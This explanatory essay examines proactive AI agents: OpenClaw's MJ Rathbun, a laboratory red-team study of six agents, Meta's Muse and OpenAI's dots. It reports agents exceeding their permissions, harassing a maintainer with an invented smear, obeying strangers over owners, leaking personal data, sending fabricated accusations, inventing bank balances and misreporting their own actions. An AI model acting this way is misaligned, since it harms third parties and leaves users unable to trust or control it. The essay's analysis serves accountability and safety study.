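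The project required a human who understood each new piece of code. Willison noted that week that the task was also labelled "Good first issue", which marks work set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had left the improvement for a new programmer to learn from, even though describing and measuring it took him longer than making it himself would have.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him by name of insecurity and prejudice. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact in the post. A copy at Longterm Wiki shows that the post's URL contains the date 11 February. The agent linked to the post under the rejected code. It later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

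About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair that included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

### What the operator had asked for

The person running MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously six days after the attack, around 17 February. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions of its account, look for new projects and respond to comments. It was to blog often so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. By this account, MJ Rathbun was an ambient agent in the full sense, and it visited the matplotlib discussion because a timer or a mention had prompted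 it.

When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Unlike Yue, whose agent lost her instruction to ask first, this operator had told the agent to stop asking, and it did. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent only "you should act more professional".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". As written, the line contradicts the denial, but judging from the sentences around it, the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

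The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it is right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. A blogger whom Shambaugh quotes considers this a very tame configuration, and it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator may not have written all of it. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

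Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is a record of the account's activity, which he had compiled a few days earlier with a reader's help. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. It also published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody instructed it just before the attack, because only the operator has the chat logs.

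The operator's name also stayed unknown. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which proves that whoever wrote it could publish there, but not that the account is true. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. It is unclear which model wrote the attack. The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

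Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether a person ordered the attack, because easily produced, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That seems right about the danger, but the difference matters a good deal for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to read what the agent posted.

The operator was in the best position to prevent the harm, by reading posts about named people before they went out. The operator did take precautions, running MJ Rathbun on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. These protected the operator's personal data from the agent but did not protect the people it wrote about.

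### Finding the person behind an agent

An OpenClaw agent can be very hard to trace. Nobody needs to register to run one, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account. Nobody has a list of OpenClaw's users or can shut down their agents centrally, whereas the company behind a hosted assistant can look up its customer and switch the assistant off. Shambaugh could only publicly ask the owner to come forward, and to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

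The Ars Technica article also spread falsehoods about Shambaugh that an AI system had written. The site withdrew the article and admitted within days what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 reader comments followed, from people who were angry and knew who was responsible. The operator's apology, by contrast, was anonymous and, as The Decoder reports, conditional ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you").

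A Casualty Actuarial Society magazine later asked what would happen if agents began writing its articles or sitting the profession's exams. It supposed that the people behind them would quickly be identified and disciplined, then added "wouldn't they?" The doubt is reasonable, but actuaries at least have a membership and a way to discipline members, while an open-source project takes contributions from any account.

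Shambaugh repaired most of the damage himself. He spent hours that day writing his side of the story, and was better prepared to do so than most people because he already knew how OpenClaw worked and had long been careful about what he published under his own name. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then became inactive. He now wants rules that would require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable, and let people trace an agent to its owner, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

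### Twenty researchers and six agents

Both incidents involved one agent and one harmed person, and in the second, outsiders could not see the agent's instructions. During the same month, Shapira and colleagues were running OpenClaw agents in a laboratory, where the owners were known and the conversations were recorded. They gave each of six agents a virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and free use of the command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, one of them from after the two weeks, and five more in which the researchers' attempts failed.

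In most of the eleven cases, someone other than the owner gave the instructions. The agents carried out most of these requests if they did not look openly harmful, even when they were of no use to the owner. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine.

| What the agent did | Who asked for it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
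| Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a secret | A researcher who was not its owner | The owner reinstalled it by hand |
| Jarvis disclosed an invented owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details | A researcher who was not its owner | Nobody could take the information back |
| Ash and Flux wrote to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens | A researcher who was not their owner | The owner eventually stepped in |
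| Ash emailed a fabricated accusation against a named man to all its contacts | A researcher posing as its owner | Recipients wrote in within minutes to ask about it |

The agents were also inconsistent. One researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, though both ran on the same model and had the same owner. Doug later warned Mira about the request without being told to, and Mira asked their owner for guidance. An owner who had seen only Doug's refusals would have trusted Mira too much. Agents also resisted requests to forge an email's sender and to tamper with stored messages.

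Shapira and colleagues trace much of this to the lack of what they call a *stakeholder model*, a stable picture of whom the agent serves, who else is affected and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. A line in a file naming the agent's owner doesn't solve this, because the model receives that line and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and cannot verify either. The real owner could usually settle matters as soon as he stepped in. Ash spent more than an hour promising a researcher that it would leave the chat server, but dropped the idea as soon as its owner told it to stay.

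Some requests also became ambient work without the owner's agreement. When asked to monitor a file, Ash set up two background programs with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. During the nine-day exchange, Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In both cases, a person had made a single request, and the owner's machine kept working on it after the conversation had moved on.

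The owners also could not always rely on what the agents told them. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. After an unattended run, users often read only the agent's own report, so a false report can hide a mistake until someone checks.

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were trying to provoke them rather than measure their rate. The agents were also not very ambient. Humans started most of their actions, and heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run. Even after an update on 10 February fixed some of the faults, the agents mostly asked for detailed instructions and did not use heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals unless people explicitly told them to. This is some reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun acted without any encouragement, though its operator had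 given it explicit scheduling instructions, which most of the laboratory's agents lacked.

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might answer for Ash's wiped email: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the OpenClaw developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose between them, and conclude that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. This uncertainty did little practical harm in the laboratory, because everyone knew who had asked for what and the owner could reinstall his email. Legal responsibility is a harder question, but it rarely arises in practice until someone can identify at least one of the humans on that list.

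### "You chose to run it"

Many people had little sympathy for OpenClaw's users. The software was a few months old, and Gizmodo called its security weaknesses "pretty obvious". A writer at the security firm Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, says that trying to make OpenClaw fully safe is futile, because removing its powers would leave only a more complicated way to use an ordinary chatbot. On this view, people install it for its broad access and can't complain when the agent uses it. Shapira and colleagues say they did not mean to criticise an unfinished product.

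This is a fairly strong reply to Yue. She understood the technology better than almost anyone, and most of the harm was to her own mailbox. But she had agreed to let the agent read and suggest, and had tested it first. She accepted the risk that it would go wrong without agreeing to the deletions.

The reply doesn't apply to Shambaugh, who had not installed anything and whose project's rules already excluded contributions of this kind. Nor does it apply to the people whose messages were among the 124 emails, or to whoever received the false accusation from Ash. If anything, knowingly choosing experimental software counts against the operator when a third party gets hurt.

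Since February, Steinberger has taken a job at OpenAI and a foundation has joined him in developing OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. ClawDocs' *Automation & Integrations*, an unofficial guide, describes a single setting that turns off every automation, including heartbeats, and a rule that disables any scheduled job after ten failures in a row. The setting would help an owner who has already noticed a problem. The rule only catches jobs that fail, whereas Yue's agent was deleting emails successfully and MJ Rathbun published its post without errors. Neither the setting nor the rule would help someone an agent has written about find out who owns it.

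## Meta's Muse: what users and other people agreed to

People who installed OpenClaw mostly knew they were trying something experimental, but Meta offered the same kind of agent to the general public. It launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a fuzzy mascot called Jolly, and was advertising it in the New York subway by October. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times by mid-November, and about a quarter of those who had set up an account came back each day, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026).

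### What Muse connects to and does unprompted

Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. Users chat with it in its app or on WhatsApp. They can also connect it to other services. For email, they choose whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. Muse can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate prices and pay with a single-use card number.

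Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also promises unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list made from a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and gets back to her when something changes. If she is planning a dinner party, it can recall her friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. By contrast, Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) promised that the company's AI assistant of the time could not message anyone first and that, in group chats, it read only the messages that called on it.

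A second agent, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send out of the virtual machine. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Its questions go directly to the user, so that text planted in an email can't alter them. Meta's executives worried that people who had to approve every small step would start approving without looking. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

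Sentinel controls what leaves the machine. At the launch, Mark Zuckerberg assured users that they would decide what Muse may read: "You choose which apps and services Muse has access to" (The National, 2026). Within three weeks, one user had publicly disputed that assurance and another had complained about something Muse had sent.

### The columnist's messages

Jason Aten, a technology writer for the magazine *Inc.*, was chatting with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to compile the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. "I never gave it permission to read my messages," Aten wrote, and he remembered explicitly refusing, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

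Muse was rather helpful in correctly working out that Aten owed a column and finding him a subject. But Aten complained that it could only do so by reading something he thought he had kept from it, and that it gave him a false account when he asked what it had done. Meta promises users a complete record of Muse's actions, and a record made by software would be much better evidence than the model's own explanation.

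The most likely technical explanation involves two settings on Apple's Mac computers. One, called accessibility, which Apple built for people with disabilities, lets an app operate other apps. The other lets an app capture the screen. An agent with both can open a messaging app and read the messages on screen, without any connection to the messaging service. Reuters later found that Muse could read Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on a Mac in this way. Muse may have read Aten's messages the same way. However, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported that Muse was uploading past messages as well as current ones, which would have required scrolling back or some other method.

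In November, in reply to the reports about Signal, Meta explained that a Mac user has to click to allow accessibility and screen recording, and then confirm the choice on a separate settings screen, according to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026). Nobody does that by accident. But if Aten took those steps, he let Muse operate his Mac and also refused to let it read his messages. The software acted on the permission as though he had never refused.

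Apple changed the arrangement in the week of 18 November, when it updated the Mac's operating system to give people more control over the data that agents use.

### The Marketplace seller's address

Matt Robb asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Robb's screenshots, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup. Robb says he didn't know anyone had been invited until after the buyer had come to his building and waited. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* adds that the buyer had driven half an hour, and left angry and without the keyboard. Robb also thought the price Muse had agreed was bad.

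David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026) noted on 28 September, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that this reply did not settle what had happened to Robb, and the screenshots could not settle it either.

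At least three explanations fit what Robb and Singleton said. Robb may have approved the pickup in a hurry and forgotten, the habit Meta's executives feared. Muse may have sent the address without any permission, in which case Sentinel failed. Or Robb may have given Muse standing permission to deal with buyers, and the software may have treated the address as one more message to a buyer. The third seems quite plausible to me, because "yes, it's still available" and a home address go through the same channel. A check on whether Muse may write to buyers would allow both messages, so only a check on their contents would stop the second.

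Under that explanation, Singleton could be right that Muse followed instructions, and Robb could still have a fair complaint. Someone selling a keyboard to a local buyer normally tells the buyer where to collect it, but is also normally at home and knows that someone is coming. Robb presumably took this for granted when he gave Muse the job, as the baker takes her school run for granted.

A Meta employee reported in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta had said at launch that Muse checks with the user before it buys anything. If the employee's account is right, either the check failed or an earlier permission had satisfied it.

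Robb afterwards told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without asking him. An instruction like that depends on the model remembering and applying it, as Summer Yue discovered with OpenClaw. The buyer had wasted an hour driving and could not give Muse any such instruction. Liability law would determine whether Robb or Meta owed him anything.

### The reminder about a Signal message

Another Meta employee had Muse on her personal phone, and it reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote to colleagues, adding that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked.

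Signal uses *end-to-end encryption*, which means only the sender's and the recipient's devices can unscramble a message. The sister's phone scrambles her text before sending it, and Signal's servers pass it on without being able to unscramble it. The recipient's phone then unscrambles it so she can read it.

The message is exposed after that, when Signal passes the sister's name and some or all of her text to Android, the phone's operating system, to display in a notification. Android lets a user give an app permission to read notifications, which is useful for smartwatches, for example. An app with that permission receives the text that Signal passed on. Muse therefore doesn't need a key or have to break the encryption, because it reads the message after the phone has decrypted it.

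Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so any text it uses has to be sent there. Meta says it keeps each user's virtual machine separate and out of reach of its advertising systems. It has also announced a later version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta could technically access the data in the current version. The two sisters had chosen Signal, whose operator cannot read their messages, but a copy of their conversation could end up on a computer run by Meta, which owns Signal's competitor WhatsApp.

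Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices.

| Device | Result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Permission to read notifications |
| Mac laptop | Muse read the messages | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The phone blocked the same requests | None |

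Muse did not use the Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, in either successful test, so anyone who checked the Connector to see what Muse could read would have missed Signal. The tests show what Muse could access when asked. The evidence that it raises such messages unasked still comes from the employees' posts.

Signal has since started to protect messages from some software of this kind. On 20 November it announced that it would by default stop Apple's and Google's operating systems from taking screenshots of messages for their own AI features (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). Blocking screenshots doesn't stop software from reading names and message text in notifications. A user can prevent that by setting Signal to leave them out, but she has to know there is a reason to.

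### On by default, or only if the user opts in

After the employee posted about her sister's message, a colleague replied that Muse had also surprised him with chats about apps he had never connected. He had looked into it and found Muse had permission *by default* to read notifications on Android. But Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, told reporters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, and Meta said notification access is an ordinary Android option that users "must opt in to".

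Both statements could be true. An app downloaded to an Android phone normally can't give itself notification access, and the user has to turn it on in the phone's settings, which supports Meta's statement. But an app can ask for that access during setup, in a series of requests that a new user accepts to get started. Once the user has accepted, the app's own settings can start with every use of notifications switched on. An employee who later opened those settings would find a permission he didn't remember giving, and might naturally say it was on "by default".

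Meta also pointed out that its employees' versions of Muse have some functions that the public's versions lack, so the default may have existed only in the employee versions. The Reuters tests make this less reassuring, because they indicated that the access was still there and could affect other people. But the disagreement depends on what an ordinary user sees during setup, which the tests don't show. Meta could resolve most of it by publishing the setup screens from September and the share of Android users who accepted each one.

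### Bank balances out of nowhere

One employee, who fishes, used Muse for weather and tide updates. In November it added: "BTW, two bank updates, your Capital One balance is $2722.58". It also gave him a balance at the broker Charles Schwab. He had never connected a bank or mentioned one to Muse, and he feared he was seeing someone else's accounts.

Others reported unwanted behaviour too. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about it, many from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. Employees had received messages about childcare and career advice they had not asked for, and about orders they had not placed. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one employee who got a message about collecting a coffee table, in what the employee called "not my conversation". Staff suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts.

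In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave a different explanation. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions. He wrote that when one of these activated the agent, it seemed to make something up, and it tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety". Other users had received updates on Bitcoin holdings.

Ma treats the invention as confirmed, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were made up or belonged to someone. The exact figures prove little, since a language model can produce an amount to the cent as easily as a round one. Waldvogel (2026) quotes a line from the Reuters story that many of the messages read like replies to questions the users had never submitted. This could mean that one user's answers were leaking to another, but invented messages would probably look the same. A model that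 has learned mainly by answering people may well answer a question nobody asked when it has to write without one.

I think invention is the more likely explanation, partly because Meta keeps each agent on a separate machine, and partly because a general mix-up should have delivered plenty of dull messages along with the alarming ones, though staff may have reported only the alarming ones. But the explanation comes from Meta, which would be in serious trouble if it were wrong. Meta, unlike outsiders, can check it by searching its systems for any user who had those two balances that day.

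### When silence is not an option

Even if nobody's data leaked, Muse's design had a fault. Its prompts seem to have encouraged the model to say something even when it had nothing to report, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat lets the model stay silent.

Horvitz's rule shows how much this matters. Suppose one unwanted message cancels out one useful message, so that *L* is 1. If silence is worth 0, the agent should write only when the probability *p* that the user wants the message is above 0.5. Now suppose the product counts silence itself as a small failure, worth −*s*. The agent should write when

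*p* − (1 − *p*) > −*s*, so when *p* > (1 − *s*) / 2.

With *s* at 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.1, where nine in ten messages are unwanted. With *s* at 1 or more, the agent should write every time. Nothing about the user has changed in this calculation, so the extra messages serve whoever wanted her to open the app.

The rule also applies when the agent has no real news to report. On most afternoons, for example, there is nothing new about a fisherman's tides. An agent that has to get in touch anyway can repeat itself, raise something trivial, or make something up, and a user will react faster to a false bank balance than to a remark about the weather.

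Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said it had already dealt with many of them. It gave no rate, and in an app of this size even a low rate could affect many people. If two million users each got one unprompted message a day, and Muse made up one in every 10,000 messages, 200 people a day would receive something false. The fisherman knew he had never connected a bank, but someone who had might believe the figure and spend accordingly.

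A better prompt would tell Muse to check whether anything has happened that the user would want to know, and to expect that usually nothing has. Muse would then have to cite a source for anything it reports, such as an email or a calendar entry. This check would have stopped the bank message, because there was no bank, but allowed the Signal reminder, because the sister's message was real.

### Whether a permission screen amounts to informed consent

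European data protection law defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, but the definition is still useful for judging its users' consent. Switching on a setting is unambiguous, and nobody has to use Muse, so the choice is reasonably free. It is harder to call the consent specific or informed.

| What the user allowed | What she could reasonably expect | What Muse could do, or reportedly did |
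|---|---|---|
| Reading notifications | Noticing a delivery or a changed flight | Read a private message and bring it up |
| Operating and viewing the Mac's screen | Carrying out a task she had set | Read chats in apps she had not connected |
| Dealing with Marketplace buyers | Answering questions and haggling | Give out a home address and a pickup time |

The middle column is my guess at what an ordinary user expects, and experiments on how people judge unprompted agents are better evidence. But the mismatch arises because permission screens describe what software can technically do. "Notification access" is accurate, but she can't tell from it how the permission could affect her sister.

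Meta could fairly answer that no one can list every future use in advance, and that people often agree to open-ended arrangements. But those arrangements work because both sides know roughly what they are for. Someone who gives a cleaner a key doesn't need to specify each drawer, because both understand that she isn't there to read the letters on the desk. If she read them and then reminded her employer to write back, he would not accept that giving her the key was consent. Agents are too new for such an understanding to exist, so a company that sells one can't assume that users share its view of what the agent is for.

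I think accepting a permission screen is decent consent to the uses a person could have predicted from it, but poor consent to any others. If the user has refused the same use elsewhere, as Aten says he did, accepting the screen is not consent to that use at all. A refusal in one menu should count against a broader permission in another.

The obvious fix is for Muse to ask before it first uses something in a new way, for example, "I can see your Signal notifications. Should I use them?" Meta's worry that users will approve reflexively still applies, but less than it does to individual actions. A phone with 20 apps that send notifications would prompt 20 questions over the first few weeks, and a refusal can be permanent. The employee could have said whether she agreed before her sister's message came up, rather than afterwards in a post to colleagues.

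Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what their agent does, so someone who accepted a vague permission in September may have to answer in November for a use of it that she never imagined.

### People who never signed up

Better screens for the user would not help her sister, Aten's editor, his co-host or the dinner guests, because none of them gets a screen. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that such people cannot opt out.

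In Meta's own example, the dinner guests' diets can reveal their religion or health. A friend who doesn't eat pork may be Muslim or Jewish, and one who avoids gluten may have coeliac disease. He told his host so that she could cook for him. If Muse stores the fact, Meta holds information about his religion or health that he gave to one person for one evening. The host can tell Muse to forget it, but the friend can't, and he probably doesn't know it was stored.

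People have always taken some risk of this kind. The recipient of a message can show it to others, and email companies have searched and sorted other people's messages for decades. Muse also keeps each user's memory separate, so one host's notes about her guests should not reach another host. But a person who shows her sister's message to a friend has decided to share it, whereas notification access exposes every message to the agent whether or not she thinks about it. Signal users can set messages to disappear after a time, but that setting deletes only the copies in Signal, not a copy that an agent took from a notification.

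According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Meta also uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default. Users can switch this off. If a user asks Muse to help her answer a difficult message from her sister, her setting determines whether Meta can train on her sister's message as well as her own words.

Meta has changed course after strong objections from outsiders. In July 2026 it released a separate image generator, Muse Image, which let anyone create pictures of a person from the photos on their public Instagram account. The feature was on unless the account's owner turned it off, and Meta removed it after three days, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Instagram users could see what such pictures would look like, and they complained. The sister of a Muse user sees nothing, so a similar outcry is much less likely.

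### What privacy law offers them

Most of the relevant law predates agents like Muse, and it treats the user and the company differently. The European Union's data protection regulation exempts individuals who handle information for purely personal purposes, which would probably cover someone who lets an agent read her family's texts. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means of handling that information. A company that obtains data about a person from someone else generally has to inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Meta brings Muse to Europe, it will presumably rely on that exception, because contacting everyone who has ever texted one of its users would be impractical.

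Regulators have already applied these rules to another Meta product. In 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for not properly telling people who did not use the app that it processed their phone numbers. When users let WhatsApp check their address books, it processed every number in them. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court. A phone number reveals much less than a message, so the same reasoning should apply more strongly to Muse.

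The United States has no general federal privacy law, but its Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle such charges, including one that it had misled users about how much of their data went to apps their friends had installed. The sister's position is close to theirs, except that the people affected then were at least on Facebook and had settings of their own, however misleading. Reuters had this history in mind when it concluded that Meta was interpreting Muse users' permissions broadly, which had brought the company "hefty fines" before.

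State law gives a little help to people who message Muse users. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, but a message that Muse collected from the recipient's phone arguably came from the recipient. In 2013, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in California refused to accept that non-Gmail users who emailed Gmail users had thereby agreed to let Google scan their messages for advertising.

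Google, however, was scanning for its own purposes, while Muse reads messages on behalf of their recipient. Under federal wiretapping law, one party's consent is generally enough to make intercepting a conversation legal. If that law covers notifications at all, the sister's protection depends on whether the Muse user really consented, which in turn depends on a screen the sister has never seen.

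## OpenAI's dots: looking freely, acting with approval

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta launched Muse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI was responding to Muse and two other rivals, Instinct and Fo. A dot can look into things without asking each time, but is supposed to wait for approval before it does anything consequential. By Horvitz's calculation, an agent that is unsure what its user wants should work roughly this way. The arrangement depends on two doubtful assumptions, that looking is harmless and that people read what they approve.

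### From a morning briefing to an agent that spends money

OpenAI's first product of this kind, ChatGPT Pulse, came out as a preview in September 2025 and wrote only to its own user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), it went through the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback overnight, did some research, and had a set of short cards ready on their phone the next day. A card might suggest a quick dinner or the next step in training for a triathlon. If the user connected Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default, Pulse could also draft a meeting agenda or remind them to buy a birthday present.

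Pulse required little from its users. It showed a limited number of cards each day, and they disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question. OpenAI warned that it might give tips for a project the user had already finished, a mistake that wastes a few seconds. Many of the college students who tried it early found it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see, so much of its value came from their instructions rather than its initiative.

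OpenAI already planned to go further, to systems that would "research, plan, and take helpful actions for you". It later retired Pulse and moved its users to scheduled tasks. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* describes the lesson as a preference for proactive work that is personal, leads to action and lets the user steer. A scheduled task is easy to steer because the user writes the instruction and picks the time. Dots also look for work that the user never thought to schedule.

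At first only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could have a dot. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where regulatory approvals had taken longer. Dots could now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and Plus subscribers in the United States could use ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature available to some Pro subscribers since 13 November.

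Ortiz had been sceptical about such agents, but set up a dot after tapping the tab at random. Without further input, it began sending observations that Ortiz found amazing. Ortiz's experience also shows how little a person has to decide before a dot starts looking.

### What a dot may do between conversations

Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The user gives it goals and defines what it can do on its own. Between conversations it keeps looking for ways to help, and Reynar says it does this background research with read-only tools. It can find a problem this way but needs other tools, and usually the user's consent, to act on it.

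| What the dot does | What the user approves |
|---|---|
| Background research | Nothing each time |
| Signing in to a website | The use of a stored login |
| Claiming a refund | The request, before the dot starts it |
| Buying through Wallet | The item, the total and the card, by face or fingerprint, for every purchase |

Users can adjust the arrangement with Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also describes settings that apply to connected apps across ChatGPT. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or making changes, while "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking. A user can choose a default before connecting a particular account, so if the baker picked "Allow read actions" in September with her calendar in mind, the same choice could cover a mailbox she connects in November.

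At work, the employer may make these choices. OpenAI describes dots as enabled by default for customers on its Enterprise plan, though Ortiz puts the start of that default at 13 January, after a free trial. OpenAI's related *workspace agents*, which companies build for their staff, ask before every change unless someone alters the setting, and for some apps that person can choose "Never ask". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that such an agent can use one shared account, so the people who run it don't have to sign in themselves. If a manager connected her own mailbox, a new employee who ran the agent could cause it to send an email in her name. OpenAI advises companies to use an account that belongs to no particular person, which avoids that problem, but then the recipient has nobody obvious to reply to.

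The December release added a view of what each dot is doing, has finished and is still watching, where the user can stop or redirect a task. Like the record Meta promises for Muse, it lets the user check the agent's own account of its work. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Honesty matters because the user relies on the dot's description when approving an action, and if that description is false, she can approve the wrong action even after reading it carefully.

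### A $300 refund, from noticing to sending

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example that moves from looking to acting. A user bought a television a few weeks ago. Her dot notices that it now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve".

The dot can notice this only if it knows about the purchase, perhaps from a receipt in her email, and compares the price she paid with today's. She probably never asked it to watch the price of a television she already owned. But she gave it access to the receipt when she connected her email, and general authority to look for ways to help when she set it up. It needs no further permission to check the shop's policy. If the dot is wrong at this stage, she loses only the time it takes to read a message.

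When she taps "approve", she authorizes the dot to make one claim with one shop. Her approval is close to a typed request, except that the dot wrote it. If she had written it herself, she would at least have thought about what she wanted. Because she only accepted it, she may not know what the dot left out, for instance that a price-match claim would end her right to return the television.

The limits of that authority are less clear. The shop may require her to sign in, which calls for a separate approval. It may then offer store credit instead of cash, or ask for a photograph of the receipt, which also shows her other purchases. Her approval of "a refund request" could plausibly cover sending the photograph, but a dot that accepts credit instead of cash has gone beyond what she agreed to. The safest reading is that her approval covers only what she could see when she gave it, and that the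 dot should ask her about anything new.

Approving a sign-in is riskier than it sounds, because a website lets a signed-in visitor do everything the account holder can. A dot that signs in to an airline to check a departure time may also be able to see a passport number or cancel the flight. After sign-in, only the later checks limit what the dot does in the account.

The refund is also a flattering example, because the user stands to gain $300 and the shop has a policy for such claims. Suppose a dot instead finds an unpaid invoice from the flour supplier in the baker's email. It can check that no payment has left her account, look up the due date and prepare a transfer, all without changing anything. But the dot is guessing that she forgot to pay. She may be withholding the money because the last delivery was three sacks short, a complaint she made by phone. If she approves the transfer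 in a hurry, she gives up her best leverage for getting the missing sacks.

Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, who tried dots before the launch, had one decline a request from a radio show because it clashed with his schedule. Someone in his position might prefer to do the show and move the other appointment. If Newton approved the refusal first, he had the chance to do that. If he had given the dot standing permission to decline anything that clashed, he might not have found out about the request until the producer had booked someone else.

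### What read-only access prevents, and what it doesn't

Read-only access is a strong protection against harm from an agent's actions. An agent that can only read can't delete 200 emails, as Summer Yue's agent did, or give a stranger a home address, as Matt Robb says Muse did. This protection doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction or on the user being awake.

Requiring approval for actions doesn't limit what a dot reads. As with Muse, the text of any email that a dot uses goes to the company's computers, whether or not the sender would agree. The dot can also keep information from an email after the reason for reading it has passed. A user who connects her email so that her dot can watch for a parcel has no obvious use for a note about her brother's divorce, but the dot might save one anyway, because an agent that is always looking for ways to help can't tell in advance which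 facts will be useful.

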